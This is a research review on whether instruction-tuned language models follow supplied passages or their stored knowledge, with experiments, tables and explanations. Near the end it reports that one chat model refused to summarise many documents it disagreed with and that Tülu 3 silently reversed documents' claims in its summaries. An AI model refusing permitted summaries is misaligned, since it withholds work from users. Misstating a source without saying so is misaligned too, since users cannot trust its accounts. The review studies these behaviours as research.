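Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it on requests paired with good responses. Many of the requests include a text to work from, such as an article or a table of scores, so the training should make the model rely more on supplied text. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that this reliance rises at first, but most of the gain then disappears.

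The instruction-tuning experiment differs from the T5-RG comparison in two ways. Many of its training examples contain supplied text, whereas T5-RG's pre-training examples contained none. The supplied text also competes with knowledge stored in the model's weights, rather than with the dialogue history. If a passage gives Afghanistan's capital as Herat, the model can answer "Herat" from the passage or "Kabul" from its weights.

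### Tests with false passages

When a passage agrees with what a model already knows, a correct answer doesn't show which source the model used. Goyal and colleagues therefore built three sets of knowledge conflicts:

- The biographies describe 500 real people under other people's names. In one, Enrico Fermi comes from fifteenth-century Vinci and paints the *Mona Lisa*.
- The world facts are 400 questions about false passages that ChatGPT wrote. In one, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the government moves to Herat.
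- The quotations ask for a famous saying with the wrong last word, for example "Absence makes the heart grow" followed by "heavy".

The main score is how often the model's output contains the answer from the supplied text. A second score is how often it contains the remembered answer, so a reply that mentions both Herat and Kabul counts towards both scores.

The researchers tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three general instruction datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, for up to two passes through the data. They ran the conflict tests every 50 steps. With Llama2-7B on TULU, reliance on the supplied text rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the world facts alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The other models and datasets showed the same rise and fall.

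The tuned Llama2-7B had lost about 25 of the 30 points it had gained, so it followed the text only slightly more often than the untuned model.

Meanwhile, the model's average score kept rising on four standard benchmarks, including SQuAD, which consists of questions about true passages. The model was therefore not generally getting worse at reading, but it became less likely to give the passage's answer when it had learned a different one in training. Knowledge utility would probably not have shown this change, because Zhu and colleagues did not test such conflicts.

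The tests measure which source the model follows, not whether it should, so a lower score doesn't always mean a worse answer. A passage about 2030 doesn't change the capital of Afghanistan today, and someone who asks who painted the *Mona Lisa* may want the truth even if the passage says otherwise.

### Explanations that failed

The drop in reliance on the quotations doesn't look like typical overfitting, which usually hurts performance on other tests and begins after repeated passes through the data. The benchmark scores kept improving, and reliance peaked well before the end of the first pass.

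New facts learned in tuning could also have caused the decline. A model that learns from Alpaca that Paris is the capital of France might then answer "Paris" even when the passage gives Lyon. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals. Goyal and colleagues removed these, tuned Llama2-7B on the rest, and tested it on passages with false capitals. Its reliance on the passages still rose and then fell.

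Around 70% of Alpaca's examples have no supplied text, which could teach a model to answer from memory. But reliance on the supplied text also fell when the researchers trained only on the examples with a text, and even when they trained on SQuAD. Examples without text are therefore not necessary for the fall, though they could still make it worse.

Reliance on the supplied text still fell when the test prompt included the instruction "Answer the question based on the input context only". It also fell when training updated all of the model's weights, instead of the small set of added weights used in the main experiments.

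### Emmy and Einstein

The fall in reliance nearly vanished when the researchers removed examples that the model could answer without the text. In their illustration, the model gets a passage saying that Emmy loved playing the violin and must answer which instrument Emmy played. The model has no information about Emmy, so it needs the passage. If Einstein replaces Emmy, the model can answer from the passage or from memory.

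To find Einstein-like examples in Alpaca, the researchers measured how well the model predicted each response without the supplied text, then discarded the most predictable quarter. During training on the rest, reliance on the supplied text barely fell, and with the same filter on SQuAD it did not fall at all. A smaller dataset can't be the whole reason, because reliance had still fallen when the model was trained on the much smaller set of Alpaca examples with text. Still, removing a random quarter would have been a cleaner comparison.

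Long responses can also become predictable from their own earlier words. Suppose the request is to list a country's top goalscorers, and the text names the country. In training, the model predicts each word given the correct words before it, so after the first player's name it can recall the others without using the text again.

According to Goyal and colleagues, Emmy examples have the most influence on how training changes the weights early in tuning, because the model does badly on them. The model therefore learns to use the supplied text. Once it has learned this, Einstein examples have more influence, and the model can lower its remaining loss on them by using what it remembers.

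### The account in a one-layer model

Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a model with one attention layer. Its input has three parts: the answer in the passage ("violin"), the subject ("Einstein") and the relation ("instrument"). The model divides its attention between the passage and the subject. If a is the passage's share, the score for the correct answer is

score = a × (score from the passage) + (1 − a) × (score from the subject)

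Training changes how the model divides its attention, but leaves the scores from the passage and the subject fixed. If p is the probability of the correct answer, each example pushes attention towards the passage in proportion to

a(1 − a) × (1 − p) × (score from the passage − score from the subject)

In the Einstein example, training shifts attention away from the passage, because the model's memory predicts the answer better than the passage does. Training shifts attention only slightly when the model already gives the answer a high probability, or when nearly all the attention is already in one place.

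The balance can reverse, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the passage gives "violin" a score of 4, Einstein's name gives it 7 and Emmy's name gives it 0, while 99 other possible answers score 0. Attention starts evenly divided between the passage and the name. One large update then moves attention towards the passage, and moves it further for Emmy than for Einstein because each example also has features of its own.

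| Stage | Example | Attention to the passage | Probability of "violin" | Push towards the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Emmy | 50% | 0.07 | +0.93 |
| | Einstein | 50% | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| After the update | Emmy | 98% | 0.34 | +0.05 |
| | Einstein | 78% | 0.52 | −0.25 |

At the start, the push from Emmy's example is over four times as strong as the push from Einstein's. After the update, Emmy's example has almost no attention left to gain and Einstein's answer has become less probable, so the net push is now away from the passage.

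Suppose a test passage says that Einstein played the piano and gives "piano" a score of 4. Of the probability that goes to "piano" or "violin", "piano" gets 18% at the start and 83% after the update. If attention to the passage then drops to 60%, the share for "piano" falls to 40%, and the model returns to its remembered answer, "violin".

The effect is stronger if training can also change what the model stores, because the model then memorises that Emmy plays the violin and her example becomes more like Einstein's. Examples with no passage, which only ask for a remembered fact, also add to the effect by increasing the initial push towards the subject.

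The filtering experiment is better evidence for this explanation than the proof, which covers only the first two updates and relies on a learning rate that grows with the number of training examples. Real tuning takes hundreds of much smaller steps. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the supplied text did rise and then fall during training on Alpaca, but Goyal and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from that.

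### Remedies with narrow benefits

Filtering worked best, but it lowered scores on standard benchmarks. It also requires data that keeps the supplied text separate from the request, which many instruction collections don't do.

The second remedy was to add examples with false passages, so that answering from memory would be wrong during training too. When these equalled 10% of Alpaca, reliance on the supplied text improved notably on the biographies, which resemble the added examples, but not on the quotations. SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%, a large loss for a model that will mostly read true passages. In TULU, where the added examples made up only 1% of the data, they barely helped and did not noticeably reduce SQuAD accuracy.

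The third approach was to train only the query and key matrices, which determine where the model attends. This limits how many new facts it can memorise. The model relied more on the supplied text for the world facts, but not for the biographies or quotations, and its benchmark scores could fall.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, whose proof appeared earlier in connection with T5-RG, supports nearly the opposite advice. In that paper, training only the value matrix preserved the model's use of information in the input. The training data probably explains the difference. Changes to attention can teach a model to use supplied text if the training inputs contain useful text, but otherwise they can only disrupt its existing ability to do so.

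Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) provide some support for this in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on exam questions, each with eight relevant documents in the input. Models in which they trained only the attention layers did better with helpful documents, but false ones misled them more often. Models in which they trained only the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts, did better without documents.

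### What carries over to response-generation pre-training

Reliance on supplied text cannot have risen and then fallen during T5-RG's pre-training, because none of the examples supplied any facts. The pre-training therefore included neither the Emmy examples that raise reliance nor the Einstein examples that lower it.

The result about examples without a passage is closer to T5-RG's situation, since WikiDialog's questions without their source passages resemble these examples. In the one-layer model, such examples raise the subject's attention score and leave the passage's score unchanged. Attention shares must add up to one, so the passage's share falls. But the result describes a single update to a model that is also learning from examples with passages, so it doesn't predict what 22,000 updates without passages would do.

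The account applies more directly to the later fine-tuning, when T5-RG did receive facts. Any reply it could already predict from the dialogue history was an Einstein example, and T5-RG may have had more of these than plain T5. This could have slowed its learning on Wizard of Wikipedia, but not on MultiWOZ, where a phone number is an Emmy example for both models.

Keyword-guided pre-training is also easier to understand this way, because supplying the least predictable words of a reply makes most training examples resemble Emmy's. By this reasoning, random keywords should work less well, since the model could guess many of them anyway. Zhu and colleagues' results only partly support this.

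Goyal and colleagues did not test dialogue models. A direct test would be to change 1985 to 1995 in passages like the one about Radiohead, then track how often T5 and T5-RG repeat the false date during fine-tuning.

### Newer models

The closest study to a replication did not find a marked fall in reliance on the supplied text. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tuned Llama-3.2-1B on newer instruction data and tested it throughout tuning on conflict questions from Goyal and colleagues and from another dataset. The model gave the answer from the text about 80% to 90% of the time on both. This challenges the idea that instruction tuning always produces the rise and fall. However, a model with one billion weights may have less stored knowledge to compete with the text, and the researchers were studying a different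 question, which was which texts models follow.

They found that tuning made models favour texts that were short, fluent and worded like the question. The average can therefore stay steady even when a model changes how it uses what it reads. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. DPO largely removed these preferences from the one-billion-weight model, but it strengthened the preference for text worded like the question in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on different preference data.

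Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared several kinds of further training on an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a false passage about each of 1,089 facts it knew. The table counts only answers that matched either the passage or the model's memory.

| Further training | Answers that followed the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
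| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers | 56.9% |
| Fine-tuning without conflicts | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuning with 78% conflicts | 62.0% |
| DPO on conflicts | 64.6% |

Fine-tuning without conflicts did not lower reliance, but these results cover only the end points, so a rise and fall in between would not show up. The reinforcement learning result is closer to that of Goyal and colleagues. Training raised the model's score on questions with true passages from 44.2 to 56.3, but its reliance on false passages hardly changed.

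DPO did much better on ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied its training pairs. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first fifth of training and reached 96.1% by the end, without falling along the way. This fits the account, because training that favours the passage over memory contains few Einstein examples. The much smaller gain in the table suggests that this training, like adding false passages to Alpaca, helps most on tests that resemble the training data.

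DPO also doesn't help every model. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), a similar DPO method raised exact-match accuracy on ConFiQA's single-step questions from 49.0% to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, but left Qwen3-8B at about 64%. The paper's own method detects which statements in a passage contradict the model's stored knowledge and trains the model to attend to them. With this method, Llama reached 91.7% and Qwen reached 94.3%.

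Gupta and Gupta also examined the model's internal activity before any further training and found a pattern that distinguished answers based on the passage from answers based on memory. Strengthening this pattern without further training produced 35% of DPO's gain, with no noticeable side effects. The model could evidently already follow passages, and further training made it do so more often. The fall that Goyal and colleagues observed may likewise mean that the model used this skill less often rather than lost it, which would make the fall easier to reverse.

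Training with relevant text can also make a model rely on it too much. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied how many of the eight documents in each Qwen3 training example were relevant to the question. Training with a higher number of relevant documents improved accuracy when the test documents were helpful, but reduced it when the test documents were false or absent. This seems to contradict the fall on SQuAD, but their exam questions are difficult, so the models probably needed the documents more often. The researchers also compared finished models and did not track reliance during training.

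The length of the fine-tuning inputs may also matter. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) reports that training on short inputs makes models favour stored knowledge, training on long ones makes them favour the supplied text, and mixing the two reduces both biases.

Whatever happened during their training, commercial chat models now follow a short false passage almost every time on a simple test. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

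The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, five models almost always followed it. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the document between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. Following the text less often is correct in the second case, and *Task Matters* (2025) similarly warns that relying more on supplied text does harm when the answer should come from stored knowledge.

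Claude and GPT-5.5 again showed some resistance when they had already answered the question in an earlier turn, accepting the false sentence 85.1% and 84.0% of the time. Gemini's rate barely changed. Claude's acceptance rate was 95.3% for obscure facts and 71.7% for famous ones. In these conversations, the remembered answer was in the dialogue history as well as in the weights, so the supplied text conflicted with both.

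## Training chat models with and without supplied text

The 2022 experiments did not isolate the effect of having facts in the input, because the grounded training also added new examples or ran for longer. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on chat models by keeping the training responses the same and removing only the passages that supported them.

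### The same responses with and without their sources

The training data were 29,000 instructions whose responses came with relevant passages, matched sentence by sentence. One copy of each model trained with the passages and another without them:

With text: P(response | instruction, passages)

Without text: P(response | instruction)

Training a chat model with and without supplied text uses the objectives of grounded generation and response generation, respectively, with an instruction in place of the dialogue history. Each supplied passage comes just before the sentence it supports. The loss covers only the response, so both copies of the model learn to produce the same words.

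Lee and colleagues trained three models this way, for about 680 weight updates each. They tested both copies of each model on 11 datasets that include a relevant text in the input. In one dataset, NQ Conflict, the passage contradicts what the model has learned.

| Model | Average of 11 datasets, trained without → with text | Natural Questions | NQ Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 59.2 | 42.3 → 55.8 | 54.1 → 75.1 |
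| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 → 61.5 | 48.0 → 46.2 | 60.7 → 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 → 66.5 | 57.2 → 66.1 | 58.2 → 71.0 |

The copy trained with supplied text scored higher in 28 of the 33 comparisons. The average gain was 5.5 points, but gains on NQ Conflict ranged from 11.6 to 21.0. Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, updating only a small set of added weights. These models gained about five points on average, so the benefit did not shrink with model size, whereas GODEL's seemed to.

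The experiment compares the two trained copies with each other but not with the untuned model, so it shows that training with text is better than training without it, but not that training without text does harm. The MultiWOZ result is stronger evidence of harm, because T5-RG did worse than the T5 it started from. The input format could also explain part of the gap between the two copies, since the copy trained without text was never trained with a passage in that position.

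T5-RG and T5 then went through the same grounded fine-tuning, which might have erased any difference between them. An extension of Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that such differences can last. They gave both copies of each model the same further training on images, including 158,000 examples that updated the language model's weights. The copy that had earlier trained with supplied text then wrote more accurate captions, with F1 scores about two points higher for all three models. For Llama 3.1, the gap was largest towards the end of long captions.

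### Where the attention went

Lee and colleagues also measured which part of the input received the most attention as Llama 3.1 generated each token of its answers to Natural Questions.

| Part receiving the most attention | Trained without text | Trained with text |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied text | 23.6% | 60.6% |
| The model's own earlier words | 51.1% | 31.7% |
| Everything else, such as the system prompt | 25.3% | 7.7% |

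Zhu and colleagues thought that response-generation pre-training makes a model answer from the dialogue history instead of the facts. In this experiment, about half of the attention missing from the supplied text went to the model's own answer. They did not mention attention to the answer in their explanation.

Attention doesn't show how much the passage affects the output, so the researchers also ran each copy with and without the passage and compared its internal activity in the two runs. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean the passage made no difference. The average was 0.83 for the copy trained without text and 0.55 for the one trained with it. This test resembles swapping the passages in the ELI5 system, but measures the model's internal activity instead of its answers.

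### What the models stored instead

When questions came without a passage, the copy trained with supplied text did worse than the copy trained without it. The two copies performed about the same on general language benchmarks, with averages of 68.4 and 68.2.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues made a second training set of false answers and passages that supported them. When trained on the false answers without the passages, the model could reproduce more of them from memory and lost more of the true ones. When the passages were included in the input, it stored less of the false material and retained more of what it had learned before. Leaving out the source evidently makes a model more likely to store the content of a response in its weights.

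This supports the conjecture about WikiDialog, whose answers T5-RG had to produce without their source passages. However, T5-RG probably memorised less, because it went through its data only once, while Lee and colleagues made three passes.

Having passages in the training data is not enough if the model also has to predict them. For Llama 3.1, adding the passage's own words to the loss reversed the benefit:

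| Training | Average of 11 datasets | NQ Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 57.7 | 60.7 |
| Passages in the input, loss on the response only | 61.5 | 72.3 |
| Passages in the input, loss on both | 55.9 | 47.0 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model has to memorise the passages to predict them well, and then relies more on its memory. If so, T5-RG's training on WikiDialog could have done similar damage, since it also had to predict Wikipedia sentences.

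One result fits poorly with Goyal and colleagues' account, in which a model should learn most from passages containing information it doesn't already know. An earlier version of the study, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), compares three kinds of training passage. The average score across the 11 datasets was 59.2 after training on passages that mostly agreed with the model's knowledge, 53.6 after training on false passages, and 49.1 after training on passages about invented entities. Artificial passages may be poorer training material, and most of the tests used true passages. Still, unfamiliar content alone did not produce better grounding.

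Lee and colleagues mixed examples with and without text in one training set and found that an even split gave the best balance. Keeping two models and choosing between them based on whether the question came with text worked slightly better. This approach averaged 56.7, compared with 55.6 for the best mixture.

### A planted sentence and the chat template

A chat model receives a conversation in a format called the chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* that the template can make a model worse at retrieving information from the user's text.

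Wang and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models, with 7 to 27 billion weights. They planted a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answered. In their example, the answer is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They varied the length of the text and the position of the sentence, and scored each response by the share of the answer's keywords it contained.

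| Version | Average of eight models | Model with the largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.0% | 100% |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 94.9% | 84.7% |
| Instruction-tuned, without chat template | 98.8% | 99.3% |

Removing the template improved the score of every tuned model. The last two rows use the same weights, so instruction tuning cannot have erased the ability to find the sentence. It seems to have taught the models to use that ability less when the markers are present. The answers from He and colleagues' dialogue models similarly varied in quality with the style of the prompt.

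T5-RG could also have kept reading skills that aren't apparent in its responses. Testing it on T5's original reading tasks, in their original format and without retraining, would show whether it still has them.

Finding a planted sentence is easy, however, because the model doesn't have to choose between the sentence and a conflicting memory, or decide whether the sentence belongs in the reply. A model that recovers on this test may not recover on harder ones.

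Wang and colleagues then measured attention in one middle layer, using the attention head (one of several parallel attention units) that attended most to the user's text. With the template, attention to the user's words fell and attention to the assistant's words rose in every model they tested.

To test whether this shift caused the errors, they reduced the attention that selected heads paid to everything except the user's words. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, the score rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. This recovered slightly less than half of the points lost with the template, even though the researchers had tuned the strength of the correction on the same test. On DROP, where answers require arithmetic on facts from a passage, the score fell from 46.2 to 45.8.

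### Few examples that need the user's text

Wang and colleagues trace the bias to training examples that a model can answer without relying much on what the user wrote. They scored each response in three instruction datasets by the amount of attention from its words to the user's turns. With their chosen threshold of 0.6, only 10% of the responses in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, counted as depending on the user's text, compared with 18% for UltraChat and 23% for WizardLM. These shares depend heavily on the threshold; at 0.5, WizardLM's rises to 34%.

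To remedy this, they add a special marker token to the user's message in the examples that pass the threshold. The model can then learn to associate the marker with close attention to the user's text, and users can add the marker to any request that needs it.

The experiment used three models on each of the three datasets. Accuracy on SQuAD improved in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The planted-sentence results varied much more. Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT improved from 33.8% to 70.1%, but the same model trained on UltraChat fell from 98.5% to 97.3%.

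The marker could also make general answers worse. GPT-4 rated out of 10 the models' answers to a varied set of requests, and the rating fell in three of the nine cases. The largest drop, from 6.5 to 5.7, was for the ShareGPT model that had improved so much at finding the planted sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest that a marker can become associated with other features of the examples it appears in, especially when those examples are few and unusual. The marker was present in all these tests, so a user who left it out of general requests might avoid the loss.

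### The trade-off with following instructions

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model in much the same order as T5-RG. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from supplied text. They then trained it on about 257,000 instruction examples, after filtering out those that came with a text.

The model's faithfulness on longer answers and summaries fell from 0.82 to 0.55, as scored by a classifier that checks each sentence of the answer for a supporting sentence in the supplied text. Length was not the only cause of the drop. This training made the model write more, which leaves more room for unsupported claims, but the score also fell substantially for answers no longer than the reference.

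This is the most direct evidence in a chat model that training on conversations and instructions without supplied text can reduce faithfulness. Overlap with the reference answers fell only from 0.34 to 0.32, so a standard similarity score would not have shown most of the loss. But unlike T5-RG, the model had no grounded fine-tuning afterwards, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss would remain after training on 50 or 200 grounded dialogues.

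Wu and colleagues also tried the reverse order. They started with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations, and trained it on tasks with supplied text. GPT-4 rated how well the model followed open-ended instructions.

| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, longer answers | Faithfulness, short extracts | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
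| Tasks with supplied text | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Those tasks mixed with instructions | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| The mixture, then 8,000 selected responses | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| The mixture, then 2,000 selected responses | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Training only on tasks with supplied text nearly doubled faithfulness on longer answers, but it cut the instruction-following score by 37.9%. The rise in faithfulness on short extracts exaggerates the improvement, because an extract counts as faithful only if the whole answer appears word for word in the text. Before this training, Vicuna tended to answer in full sentences, which would fail that test even when the facts were right.

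Shorter answers also explain some of the loss in instruction following. On a random sample of Alpaca requests, the score fell by 36.8% after training. When Wu and colleagues kept only answers of similar length before and after training, it fell by 22.0%.

In their table, ordinary mixing kept nearly all of the faithfulness gain and recovered most of the instruction following, a better result than they suggest when they describe it as far from ideal. The trade-off between the two is therefore severe mainly when a model trains on one kind of data alone.

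For the last two rows, Wu and colleagues had the mixed model write several responses to each request and trained on the highest-scoring one. The 2,000-response version used more candidates per request and a different judge. It reached a faithfulness of 0.92, but some of the gain may come from learning what scores well, because they used the same kinds of score to select the responses and to evaluate the final model.

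### Grounding scores of recent models

Scores for finished chat models indicate how much the models still ignore the knowledge they are given. The scores cannot isolate the effect of training on conversations, because the models are trained on many kinds of data.

According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can answer from a long document without adding outside information. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Gemini led GPT-5 by more than 20 points on questions the models had to answer from memory, so greater stored knowledge did not bring better grounding.

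A model can't do well on this benchmark just by saying little. The original version, which Google DeepMind (2024) introduced, first disqualifies answers that don't sufficiently address the request. AI judges then check whether the document supports the remaining answers.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured the two properties separately. He gave models data from Formula 1 races and asked them to explain decisions such as when a driver changed tyres. The relevant facts form a complete list, so he could calculate the share of a model's claims that the data supported (precision) and the share of the relevant facts that the model stated (coverage). Precision is a measure of faithfulness, while coverage is closer to knowledge utility on MultiWOZ.

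| Model | English, precision / coverage | Portuguese, precision / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.84 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.89 / 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 / 0.47 | 0.86 / 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.50 |

The models differ much more in coverage than in precision, which varies little. In Portuguese, Grok is among the most precise but covers the least. A content filter blocked 71 of the English cases for Grok and DeepSeek, so their two columns are not fully comparable.

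Santillana tested whether low coverage just reflected a tendency to give short answers by instructing five models to state every fact the data supported, but their average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. A Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights reached 0.99 precision and 0.97 coverage in English after fine-tuning on complete explanations. Those explanations followed fixed templates, so the model may have learned a formula that would not work elsewhere. Still, the result resembles the gains on MultiWOZ from training T5 to express everything in its input.

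*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested how much prompt wording matters. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received questions with triples from a knowledge graph, as in OpenDialKG. The table shows F1 against the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Facts in the prompt | Told to use only the facts | Told to use their own knowledge too |
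|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts for a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

When instructed to use only the supplied facts, the models almost never answered from memory, even when the prompt contained no facts. The resulting low score shows that they followed the instruction, not that they lacked the knowledge. The two scores with correct facts can't be compared fairly because the prompts also asked for different answer formats.

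Irrelevant material also had little effect on the models. When Canedo replaced up to about half of the prompt's 50 triples with irrelevant ones, keeping those needed for the answer, F1 changed by only 0.003. By contrast, the models that Ghaddar and colleagues fine-tuned on *FaithDial* often made errors when given a single distracting fact, although choosing what to say in a conversation is harder than answering a factual question.

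The software around a model can matter as much as its training. In *MuninAI* (2026), when Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 answered questions using ordinary document retrieval, the retrieved passages supported only 29% and 28% of the claims in their answers. When the same models worked inside an agent framework, the figures rose to 63% and 54%. The two setups gave the models different passages, so the figures reflect both how good the search was and how well the models used its results.

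### Documents that a model disagrees with

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closer to identifying a cause in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* by testing the same models after successive stages of training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One version agreed with what models typically believe and the other contradicted it. The models summarised each document, and a summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate disclaimer.

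Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99% of the documents it agreed with but only 66.7% of the others. Many of Zahraei and colleagues' documents contained health misinformation or prejudiced claims, which models learn to resist. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that the same model almost always accepted a short false sentence. When 19 open-weight models answered questions about the documents, the gap in faithfulness averaged 30.6 points on sensitive claims and 9.5 on facts and mathematics.

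Models also failed in different ways. Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the sensitive documents, so readers at least knew something was missing. After preference training, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, reversed the document's claim without saying so in 46.9% of cases.

That preference training was DPO, and it followed fine-tuning on example responses. The gap between agreeable and disagreeable documents grew during DPO in these three models:

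| Model | Gap after fine-tuning on responses | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

These stages do not separate conversations from other training data, so the small gap after the first stage could have several causes. The researchers tested the effect of safety examples by repeating the training of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 without them. Faithfulness on sensitive documents improved by 2.2 points after fine-tuning and 7.5 after DPO, but the overall gap narrowed only from 21.8 to 20.2 points.

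Changing which responses DPO rewarded had a much larger effect. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the training pairs so that the faithful summary of a disagreeable document was always preferred, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.
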